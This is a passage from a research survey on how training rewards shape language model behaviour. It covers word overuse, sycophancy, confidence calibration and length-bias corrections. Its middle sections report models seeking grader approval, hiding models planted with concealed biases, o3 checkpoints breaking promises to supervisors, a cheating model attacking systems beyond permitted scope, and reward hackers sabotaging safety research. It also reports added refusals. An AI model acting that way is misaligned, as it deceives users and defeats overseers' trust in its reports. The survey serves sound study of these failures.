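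Juzek and Ward first looked for the cause in text the model might have learned from. Words such as "delve" were far rarer in scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. The words also weren't especially common in any of the regional varieties of English they checked, which counts against the popular theory that raters in Nigeria passed on a local taste for "delve". But OpenAI hasn't published its training data, so this evidence is indirect.

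Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2-3B. They gave both versions the first halves of about 9,900 PubMed abstracts to continue. The pretrained version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. The rate for the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one, and 813 of them were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves.

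Such lists need checking by hand. "Radar" also rose sharply, because several abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model stayed on topic.

To find out whether people favour these words, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts matched for content and length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words and the other few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers who often rate answers for AI companies. After careless responses were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the words.

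The evidence for this preference is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4%. But the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The p-value reported for this analysis compares the estimate with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%.

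The preference also looks too small to explain the whole rise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, that bonus would multiply a trait's odds by about 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Beta would have to be about 0.02 to produce that increase, even if the whole bonus were for that one word.

Participants chose the abstract with more of the words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. They may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. In the earlier study, participants also tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. People recruited after a word becomes notorious may judge it differently from the original raters.

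Another weakness of the Llama comparison is that the post-trained version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward set this aside because they knew of no evidence that fine-tuning causes overuse. Later work provides some evidence. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to pick any word, and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The word's frequency in ordinary text can't explain this, because it ranked only 113th by that measure among the 122 different words the models gave.

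Parikh also tested open models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. On 96 such questions, supervised fine-tuning moved the models further than any other stage towards the answers that most models share, and later stages changed little. Still, if the fine-tuning examples came from another model, that model's reward may have started the habit.

### Finding habits that nobody suspects

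OpenAI's first investigation counted goblins only because a researcher happened to notice them. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to search without knowing in advance which words to look for. It compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and picks out the tokens with the largest differences.

One of its tests used a model from a 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues. They had trained the model on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, for example that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained it to hide these biases, and investigators tried to discover its hidden objective. Because Marks and colleagues had chosen the biases, they could check the investigators' conclusions against a known answer, which nobody can do for the goblins.

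*Diff Mining* recovered top tokens that included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language named in another of the planted biases), and "AI", the theme that connected all 52 biases. Different comparison texts revealed different biases, so a single search can miss some.

For a real model, a list like this would be a starting point. It can show that a word is unexpectedly common, but not which reward or examples made it more common. A tendency without its own vocabulary, such as giving in too easily when a user objects, would also be harder to spot.

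### Separating the reward from other causes

The designer first needs a definition of the habit that excludes legitimate uses. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a Mandarin phrase meaning "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. They labelled each use by whether the context gave a reason to reject X. Of 307 uses by models, 53% were correct but unneeded, compared with a third of 33 uses by people. Cutting every use would also have removed those that corrected a real misunderstanding.

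The next step is to run the same prompts through checkpoints from before and after each training stage. The stage where the habit becomes more common suggests where to look for the reward behind it.

| When the habit appears | Likely source | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Already present after pretraining | Pretraining text | How common it is in similar human writing |
| Rises during supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | How many examples contain it and which person or model wrote them |
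| Rises during reinforcement learning | A reward, or something that accompanies it | How each part of the reward scores matched responses |

Peng and colleagues did this with 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The phrase was more common after supervised fine-tuning than after pretraining in all five families. Its frequency rose again in both families that had a later checkpoint trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. However, ten of the 12 checkpoints used the phrase less often than people did, whereas the commercial models overused it.

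Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word takes many responses. If the word's frequency doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of responses, a designer needs about 23,500 responses from each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The designer can use less computation by choosing a few hundred places in existing text where the word could plausibly come next and comparing the probability each checkpoint assigns to it there.

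The designer should also run each checkpoint with and without the suspected system prompts. For the goblins, the most informative test would have been to run a checkpoint from before the Nerdy reward with and without the Nerdy prompt. If goblins were already about 78 times as common with the prompt, the prompt alone could explain the concentration, and the reward would have to explain only the later growth.

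If the habit rises during reinforcement learning, the designer can score matched responses with each part of the reward separately. Natural pairs, like those in OpenAI's audit, show what training reinforced, while edited pairs show whether the wording itself raises the score. Peng and colleagues rewrote "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X", which changes the order but keeps the content. When the contrast was unnecessary, three of the five reward models preferred the original in 68% to 77% of non-tied comparisons. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth favoured the rewritten version.

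The same check works on preference data. In two public datasets, preferred answers were 15% and 27% more likely than rejected ones to contain the phrase. Better answers might use it more often for other reasons, so this only shows that a model could have learned the habit from the data.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are observational and that establishing the cause would take controlled retraining. They propose starting from the same fine-tuned model, keeping the prompts and amount of training fixed, editing only the preference pairs that contain the phrase, and repeating the training with several random seeds.

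To separate the effect of a reward from that of fine-tuning data, a developer needs four versions of the model: one trained with both the suspected reward and the suspected examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. Suppose goblins appear in 0.9% of responses with both, 0.3% with either one alone, and 0.1% with neither. Each source then triples the rate, so removing only the reward would still leave a model that mentions goblins three times as often as one trained with neither.

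## Checking for preferences in substance: agreement, confidence and pleasing the grader

A reward can make a claim more common the same way it makes a word more common. If training tends to raise the probability of responses that agree with the user, the model will agree more often, just as it mentions goblins more often when training favors responses that mention them.

Unwarranted agreement is harder to measure than a verbal tic, because counting it requires knowing what the user claimed and whether the claim was true.

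### Agreeing with the user

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy broadly, as a model seeking human approval with responses that look preferable but aren't better. Agreement is the best-known form. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that all five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic. In human preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

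An accurate reward can also increase agreement. Suppose users include their own answer with a question and are right 80% of the time, while the model working alone is right 60% of the time. Always agreeing then scores 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for working alone, so a reward for correctness favours agreeing, and the model also agrees with the 20% of answers that are wrong. The small model that learned to copy suggested answers to arithmetic questions is an example. Adding training prompts in which the user is wrong would help here, but rewriting the scorer wouldn't.

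To test for sycophancy, a designer can ask each question with no suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion and with a wrong one. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time with no suggestion, 90% with a correct one and 40% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lower its accuracy by 30 percentage points, but a test that mixed correct and wrong suggestions equally would show 65% accuracy, a drop of only 5 points. For work with no answer key, such as an essay, the designer can present the same text as the user's own and as a stranger's, then compare the model's praise.

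### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

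The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

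Small changes to a reward can add up to reverse a preference that none of them would reverse alone. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.2 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.12, but all three together put it behind by 0.04. With a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a frank answer by about 11 after one change and by 0.45 after all three. Testing each change separately wouldn't reveal the reversal.

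OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but no deployment test measured sycophancy specifically. Results on the standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on that response and later called this the wrong decision.

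The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings increases flattery, and a test that uses such ratings counts the increase as an improvement even if the answers are worse.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and it doesn't describe a training run that kept the other changes but left out the ratings. The rollback restored the whole earlier model, so the recovery doesn't show which change was responsible either.

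In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users tire of flattery or bad advice has visible consequences. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and a user can be satisfied with a false belief for years. In its second post, OpenAI said it would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

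### Rewards for guessing

Rewards can also change how confident a model sounds. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because training and benchmarks reward guessing.

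A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

Guessing beats abstaining only when the expected score from guessing is above zero, that is, when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
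|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In GRPO, a penalty for wrong answers can discourage guessing only if some responses in the group are abstentions. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, three wrong ones and three that say "I don't know". If right answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. The five guesses then have an average advantage of 0.15 and the abstentions have −0.25, so training makes the model guess more. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average advantage is −0.075 for the guesses and 0.125 for the abstentions, so training makes the model abstain more.

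If all eight responses are guesses, the penalty has no effect under standard GRPO. It widens the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. A model that never abstains must therefore first learn to abstain, perhaps from fine-tuning examples.

A penalty also doesn't teach a model to state its confidence accurately when it does answer. One remedy is to have the model give a probability c that its answer is right, then subtract (c − o)² from the reward, where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the true chance is 30%, claiming 90% lowers the reward by 0.57 on average, while claiming 30% lowers it by 0.21, the smallest average reduction possible.

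The reward for correctness is still necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and claiming 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns an average reward of p², so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Accuracy alone doesn't show the effect of any of these rewards. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another abstains on 30, gets 55 right and 15 wrong. The first has higher accuracy, but it makes 40 errors and the second makes 15. A designer should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

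### Convincing wrong answers

Rewarding a model for human approval can make its wrong answers more persuasive. Wen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. The researchers reported that training made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks.

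Many later papers cited this as evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead people. But researchers who tried to build on the study found problems in its code. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, and what remained usually didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. When these researchers repeated the original training, the resulting models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

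Under these conditions, the policy could do little except guess and write a persuasive argument, which the scorer couldn't check against the story. The reviewers then gave the policy and the scorer the full text, switched to a model that could read longer inputs, and let it reason before answering. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, whereas in the original setup accuracy had slipped as reward rose.

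When the reviewers removed the text again but kept the new model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower than with the full story, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered, as well as the missing text.

The original study's first author replied that limiting the reward model's information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long document either. He also said many developers cut long inputs to save computation. The first point fairly describes some human grading, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the story as well. A policy that can't know the answer has no honest way to earn a high score.

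The criticism weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models by default, but it doesn't overturn the whole study. The reviewers corrected only one version of the story task, without repeating the human evaluations, and they didn't retrain the programming models. In the programming task, the reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem, and the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

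To check for this effect, a designer needs to measure separately how often evaluators accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers both before and after training. Evaluators first accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and later accept 45 and 35. Approval has risen from 60% to 80% with no change in accuracy, and most of the increase comes from wrong answers. Someone with access to the full source has to decide which answers are right, or the check will miss the same errors the reward does.

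### Telling reward-seeking from helpfulness

A reward-seeking model may have no fixed habit of flattery or overconfidence, since it does whatever its grader seems to reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a helpful model, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards what the user wants.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of its reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts a model took such actions without reasoning about the grader.

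Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants can also give misleading results. Some models treated the request as a test and sided with the user because they reasoned that graders would reward that, so they would appear loyal to users even though they were trying to please the grader.

The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of documents they had generated, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos. The documents described a fictional world in which the grader preferred one style of code. They covered only what the grader rewarded, not how AI models behaved, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

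Changing only the model's belief about the grader gave ambiguous results, because a model that learned that the grader liked a style sometimes inferred that users or developers liked it too, and might have adopted it for their sake. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader and another party had conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. Three invented models illustrate this measure.

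| Invented model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Gives both equal weight | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Subtracting also removes any fixed preference for comprehensions, since that would raise both rates. For most comparisons, the researchers converted each rate to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

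To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated each version's target. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader, which is plausible because training did move the gap towards users. A small positive gap is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a change between two checkpoints is easier to interpret.

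The method also identified models that Redwood Research had separately trained to reward-hack. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. According to the team's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), this difference matches Redwood's view that the Kimi model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

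### How reward-seeking changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law included as a control. This took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

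The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, because that should have widened these gaps too. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on one set of tasks that required a promise, but weaker and sometimes uncertain on two others.

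Coding style has no right answer, so the researchers repeated the test with a task about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular tool, but then can't finish its work without it. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

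| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents about task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint, compared with the documents about honesty. A second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

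Fine-tuning the late checkpoint on documents that described the grader as rewarding completion left its rate of promise-breaking about the same. Most of the difference between the two sets of documents came from the other set, which made the model more honest. This would fit a model that already expected graders to reward finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent regardless of which behavior they described the grader as rewarding.

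These results come from one training run, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model would receive, so they don't measure how often people using o3 would encounter broken promises. But they do show why a good score on an honesty test can mislead. The late checkpoint would look honest if it predicted that the test would reward honesty, and it could behave differently if that prediction changed.

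Other evidence suggests that this isn't unique to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was earning some of that reward by using the representation.

### How far the preferences spread

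If a model learns to please graders, the damage depends on whether it does so only when it sees signs that it is being graded. Hacker-Opus, Anthropic's cheating version of Claude, misbehaved mostly on tasks that looked graded, but sometimes severely. After training on 80 real environments that Anthropic's researchers knew it could exploit, it attacked systems outside the permitted scope of simulated cybersecurity tests to get a higher score. The checkpoint it was trained from never did this.

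The researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. The problem was hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests because the model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader. The comparison with the starting checkpoint doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of additional reinforcement learning, which seems to have increased reward-seeking in o3 too.

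The effects of training spread much more widely in OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, where 44 of 53 tests improved. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded these traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and three tests showed significant declines.

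In the version that used only health conversations, scores improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On a coding test with impossible tasks, the model's score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The conversations alone were not enough to produce such gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, compared with seven under the original reward.

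The good traits came with more refusals. The model fully or partly refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. These refusals don't explain the main result, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests among cases where neither model refused.

The difference in spread may come from the different cues in the two kinds of training. Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in tasks with an exploitable scorer, so it could use signs of grading to predict when cheating would be rewarded. Training rewarded the beneficial traits in realistic conversations on many subjects, where no such sign distinguished the rewarded cases from the rest. This explanation is untested, and the health-only result shows that a variety of subjects isn't essential.

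Learning to cheat can also lead models to misbehave in other ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe earlier work in which models first learned facts about reward hacking and then trained in environments they could exploit. As they began to hack, they also made attempts to sabotage safety research, among other misbehavior. Fine-tuning on insecure code has likewise produced models that behave badly on unrelated subjects. The training method and the model's prior knowledge may therefore matter as much as whether the habit is good or bad.

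Some of the beneficial results might also come from reward-seeking. A model that learned that graders like honesty would score better on honesty tests without becoming more honest elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues address this with 16 tests built from real user traffic, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The gain may be smaller because some of the improvement depends on prompts that look like tests, or because these 16 tests measure different behaviour. Contrastive fine-tuning would check this more directly by teaching the model that graders reward confident falsehoods while users want the truth. If the model stayed truthful, its honesty wouldn't depend on pleasing graders.

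Few designers can afford to fine-tune dozens of models, but they can still catch strong cases of reward-seeking by running each task with and without signs of a grader. A small difference between the two runs doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because the model may recognise the comparison as a test.

Evaluators should keep the results for the two versions separate. Suppose a model misreports its results in 40% of tasks that mention a grader and 2% of those that don't. A test set without graders would show a rate of only 2%. But if one in ten real requests shows signs of grading, perhaps because a company scores its agents automatically, the model will misreport 5.8% of the time, and about two thirds of those failures will come from the requests with signs of grading.

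## Correcting a reward and showing that the correction worked

If tests show that a reward model overvalues length, its developer can change the comparisons it learns from, its training method, the score it outputs or its internal activations. Each of these changes can make the score depend less on length, but none guarantees better answers, because training on the corrected score may make another unwanted trait more common.

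### Balancing the comparisons

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on human comparisons in which labellers chose the longer answer 66% of the time. To balance 1,000 such pairs, a developer would have to discard 320 of the 660 in which the longer answer won, or about a third of all the pairs. Some of those longer answers won because they were better, so balancing also discards evidence about quality. After Singhal and colleagues balanced their general-question data, the reward model did little better than guessing.

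A developer can add comparisons instead. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of responses designed to separate the quality of the content from its wordiness. Someone still has to decide which response in each pair should be preferred. If it is always the shorter one, the reward model may learn to penalise length, as several recent models do on mathematics problems.

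In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they ignored the legitimate influence of length. For example, assembly instructions may need 20 steps, and a scorer that ignores length could miss a clue that a five-step version is incomplete. They propose an adaptive correction and report that it reduced padding while improving the answers overall.

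### Learning the length bonus separately

The method in *ODIN* keeps all the comparisons but gives the reward model two outputs, Q for quality and L for length. During training, the sum Q + L has to predict the labellers' choices. The loss also contains terms that push the two outputs apart:

loss = ranking loss + |ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length) + |W_Q · W_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses, and W_Q and W_L are the weights that turn the model's hidden state into the two outputs. Minimising the loss pushes Q's correlation with length towards 0 and L's towards 1, while the last term makes the two outputs depend on different directions in the hidden state. L can then account for the labellers' preference for longer answers, and Q for their other preferences. After training, the developer discards L and uses Q as the reward.

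The researchers trained both an ordinary reward model and this version from Vicuna-7B, an early chat model. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 in the ordinary model to 0.01 in this version, and overall accuracy barely changed.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
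| Q output only | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |

The zero correlation makes the correction look more complete than it was. By these figures, the ordinary model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the corrected model in about 73%, while the labellers picked it in 66%. The correlation is measured across responses to many prompts, which may be why it reached zero while the model still favoured the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

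The corrected reward produced better policies at a given length. GPT-4 rated them above policies trained on the ordinary reward at average lengths of 210 tokens or more, even though the researchers had used more computation to tune the ordinary runs. Some of those ordinary runs also included a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred the new policies' answers when comparing models with similar average lengths.

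The main drawbacks are that developers must retrain the reward model and name the unwanted trait in advance. Length is easy to count, but a separate output for flattery would need a reliable measure of flattery.

### Subtracting a trait's estimated contribution

A developer can correct a reward model's scores without retraining the model. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount per character. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the average score at each length from responses of similar length, then subtracts that average.

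Suppose answers of about 200 words score 1.5 on average and answers of about 400 words score 2.1. The correction subtracts from each answer's score the average for its length. A 200-word answer that scored 1.9 then gets 0.4, and a 400-word answer that scored 2.3 gets 0.2, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. If the longer answers were better on average, the subtraction also removes some of their real advantage.

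How much this matters depends on the test. When Shinoda and colleagues applied this correction to FsfairX, its accuracy on one benchmark rose sharply when the better answer was plainer and fell almost as sharply when the better answer was more elaborate. On another benchmark, the same correction raised accuracy from 78% to 86% when the better answer was shorter and lowered it only from 95% to 93% when the better answer was longer.

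### Intervening inside the reward model

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues proposed CIRM, which changes the activity of individual neurons in the reward model while it scores an answer. They took 500 benchmark examples and found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces each of those neurons' values with its median over the examples, so the answer's length, for example, can no longer affect the score through those neurons. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues also works on internal activity, but it removes one direction from the hidden state.

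With CIRM, FsfairX scored the correct explanation of autumn leaves at −3.06 and the one with the invented hormone at −3.13, reversing its earlier preference. Across a whole benchmark, its accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. The researchers say that CIRM avoids the trade-off between accuracy on these pairs and accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, but in FsfairX it changed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons and had little effect on the bias.

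CIRM had more effect on GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, where it changed 1.7% of the neurons. The researchers had each version of GRM pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the resulting pairs. The table gives the trained models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a language model.

| Correction to GRM | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
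|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |
| Subtracting the average for each length | 47.6% | 39.8% | 2,119 |
| CIRM | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 |

The fixed penalty made answers shorter than the 1,968 characters they averaged before any of this training. It gave the best length-adjusted win rate and the worst unadjusted one, so its value depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is justified. CIRM improved both win rates without making the answers shorter. With a different policy, Gemma-2-9B, it raised the adjusted win rate slightly and lowered the unadjusted one.

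CIRM needs no retraining, but a developer has to choose how many neurons to change for each feature. The researchers searched 100 combinations to choose these numbers. They warn that the choice could overfit the 500 examples, and that the method may work less well when information about a bias is spread across many neurons.

### How one bias can replace another

Removing the reward for one trait also affects every trait that tends to occur with it. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction shifts optimisation from one unwanted trait to another and leaves the answers no better, or makes them worse.

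Suppose longer answers contain more caveats, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 across the starting model's answers. Measure both traits in standard deviations from their starting averages. The reward model adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of length and 0.1 for each standard deviation of confidence, and beta is 0.1. If both traits follow bell curves and nothing else in the reward is related to them, the best policy's averages are

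length = (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1)/0.1 = 1.5

confidence = (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.1 = 0

The reward for length makes answers longer, which adds caveats and cancels the effect of the reward for confidence. Now suppose the developer removes the length bonus completely:

length = (0 − 0.5 × 0.1)/0.1 = −0.5

confidence = (0.1 − 0.5 × 0)/0.1 = 1

After the correction, answers become shorter, as intended, but their confidence rises by one standard deviation even though the reward's bonus for confidence hasn't changed. Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers would show that the length bonus was gone and the confidence bonus was the same as before, so the developer couldn't tell from that test that the trained model would become more confident.

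In this simplified setting, removing a length bonus of size a changes the average of any other trait, including real quality, by −ρa/β, where ρ is that trait's correlation with length in the starting model's answers. If quality has a correlation of 0.2 with length, removing the bonus lowers average quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

Correcting a reward for length may have slightly increased the use of exclamation marks in one published experiment. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on preferences from GRM, its answers averaged 0.50 exclamation marks. The fixed length penalty raised this to 0.66, and subtracting the average reward for each length raised it to 0.62. These figures come from one small benchmark, so chance could explain the differences.

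### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same model with the same beta, one on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changes and whether any unwanted trait other than the targeted one changes.

| True quality | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
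|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the answers improve overall, but another bias also changes. A developer could easily mistake this for a clean success and then have to correct the second bias later. A correction usually has no effect when training had barely exploited the targeted trait.

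Overcorrection commonly happens because the developer subtracted too much or because the trait carried real information about quality. Applying the correction at partial strength helps tell these causes apart. If removing half of the length bonus improves the answers but removing all of it makes them worse, the developer removed too much. If quality falls at every strength, length was probably a useful sign of quality.

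The correction can also depend on which answers researchers use to estimate the bias. Suppose a reward model's scores rise with length up to 300 words and fall after that. If researchers used only answers under 300 words, they would measure a bonus for length, and subtracting it would penalise longer answers. Using only answers over 300 words would lead to the opposite correction, which would reward length.

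### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

R = reward model score − λ × tokens/100

The runs used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and all lasted 600 steps with beta at 0.02. At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gets about 2.7 more points of reward.

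| Measurement | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

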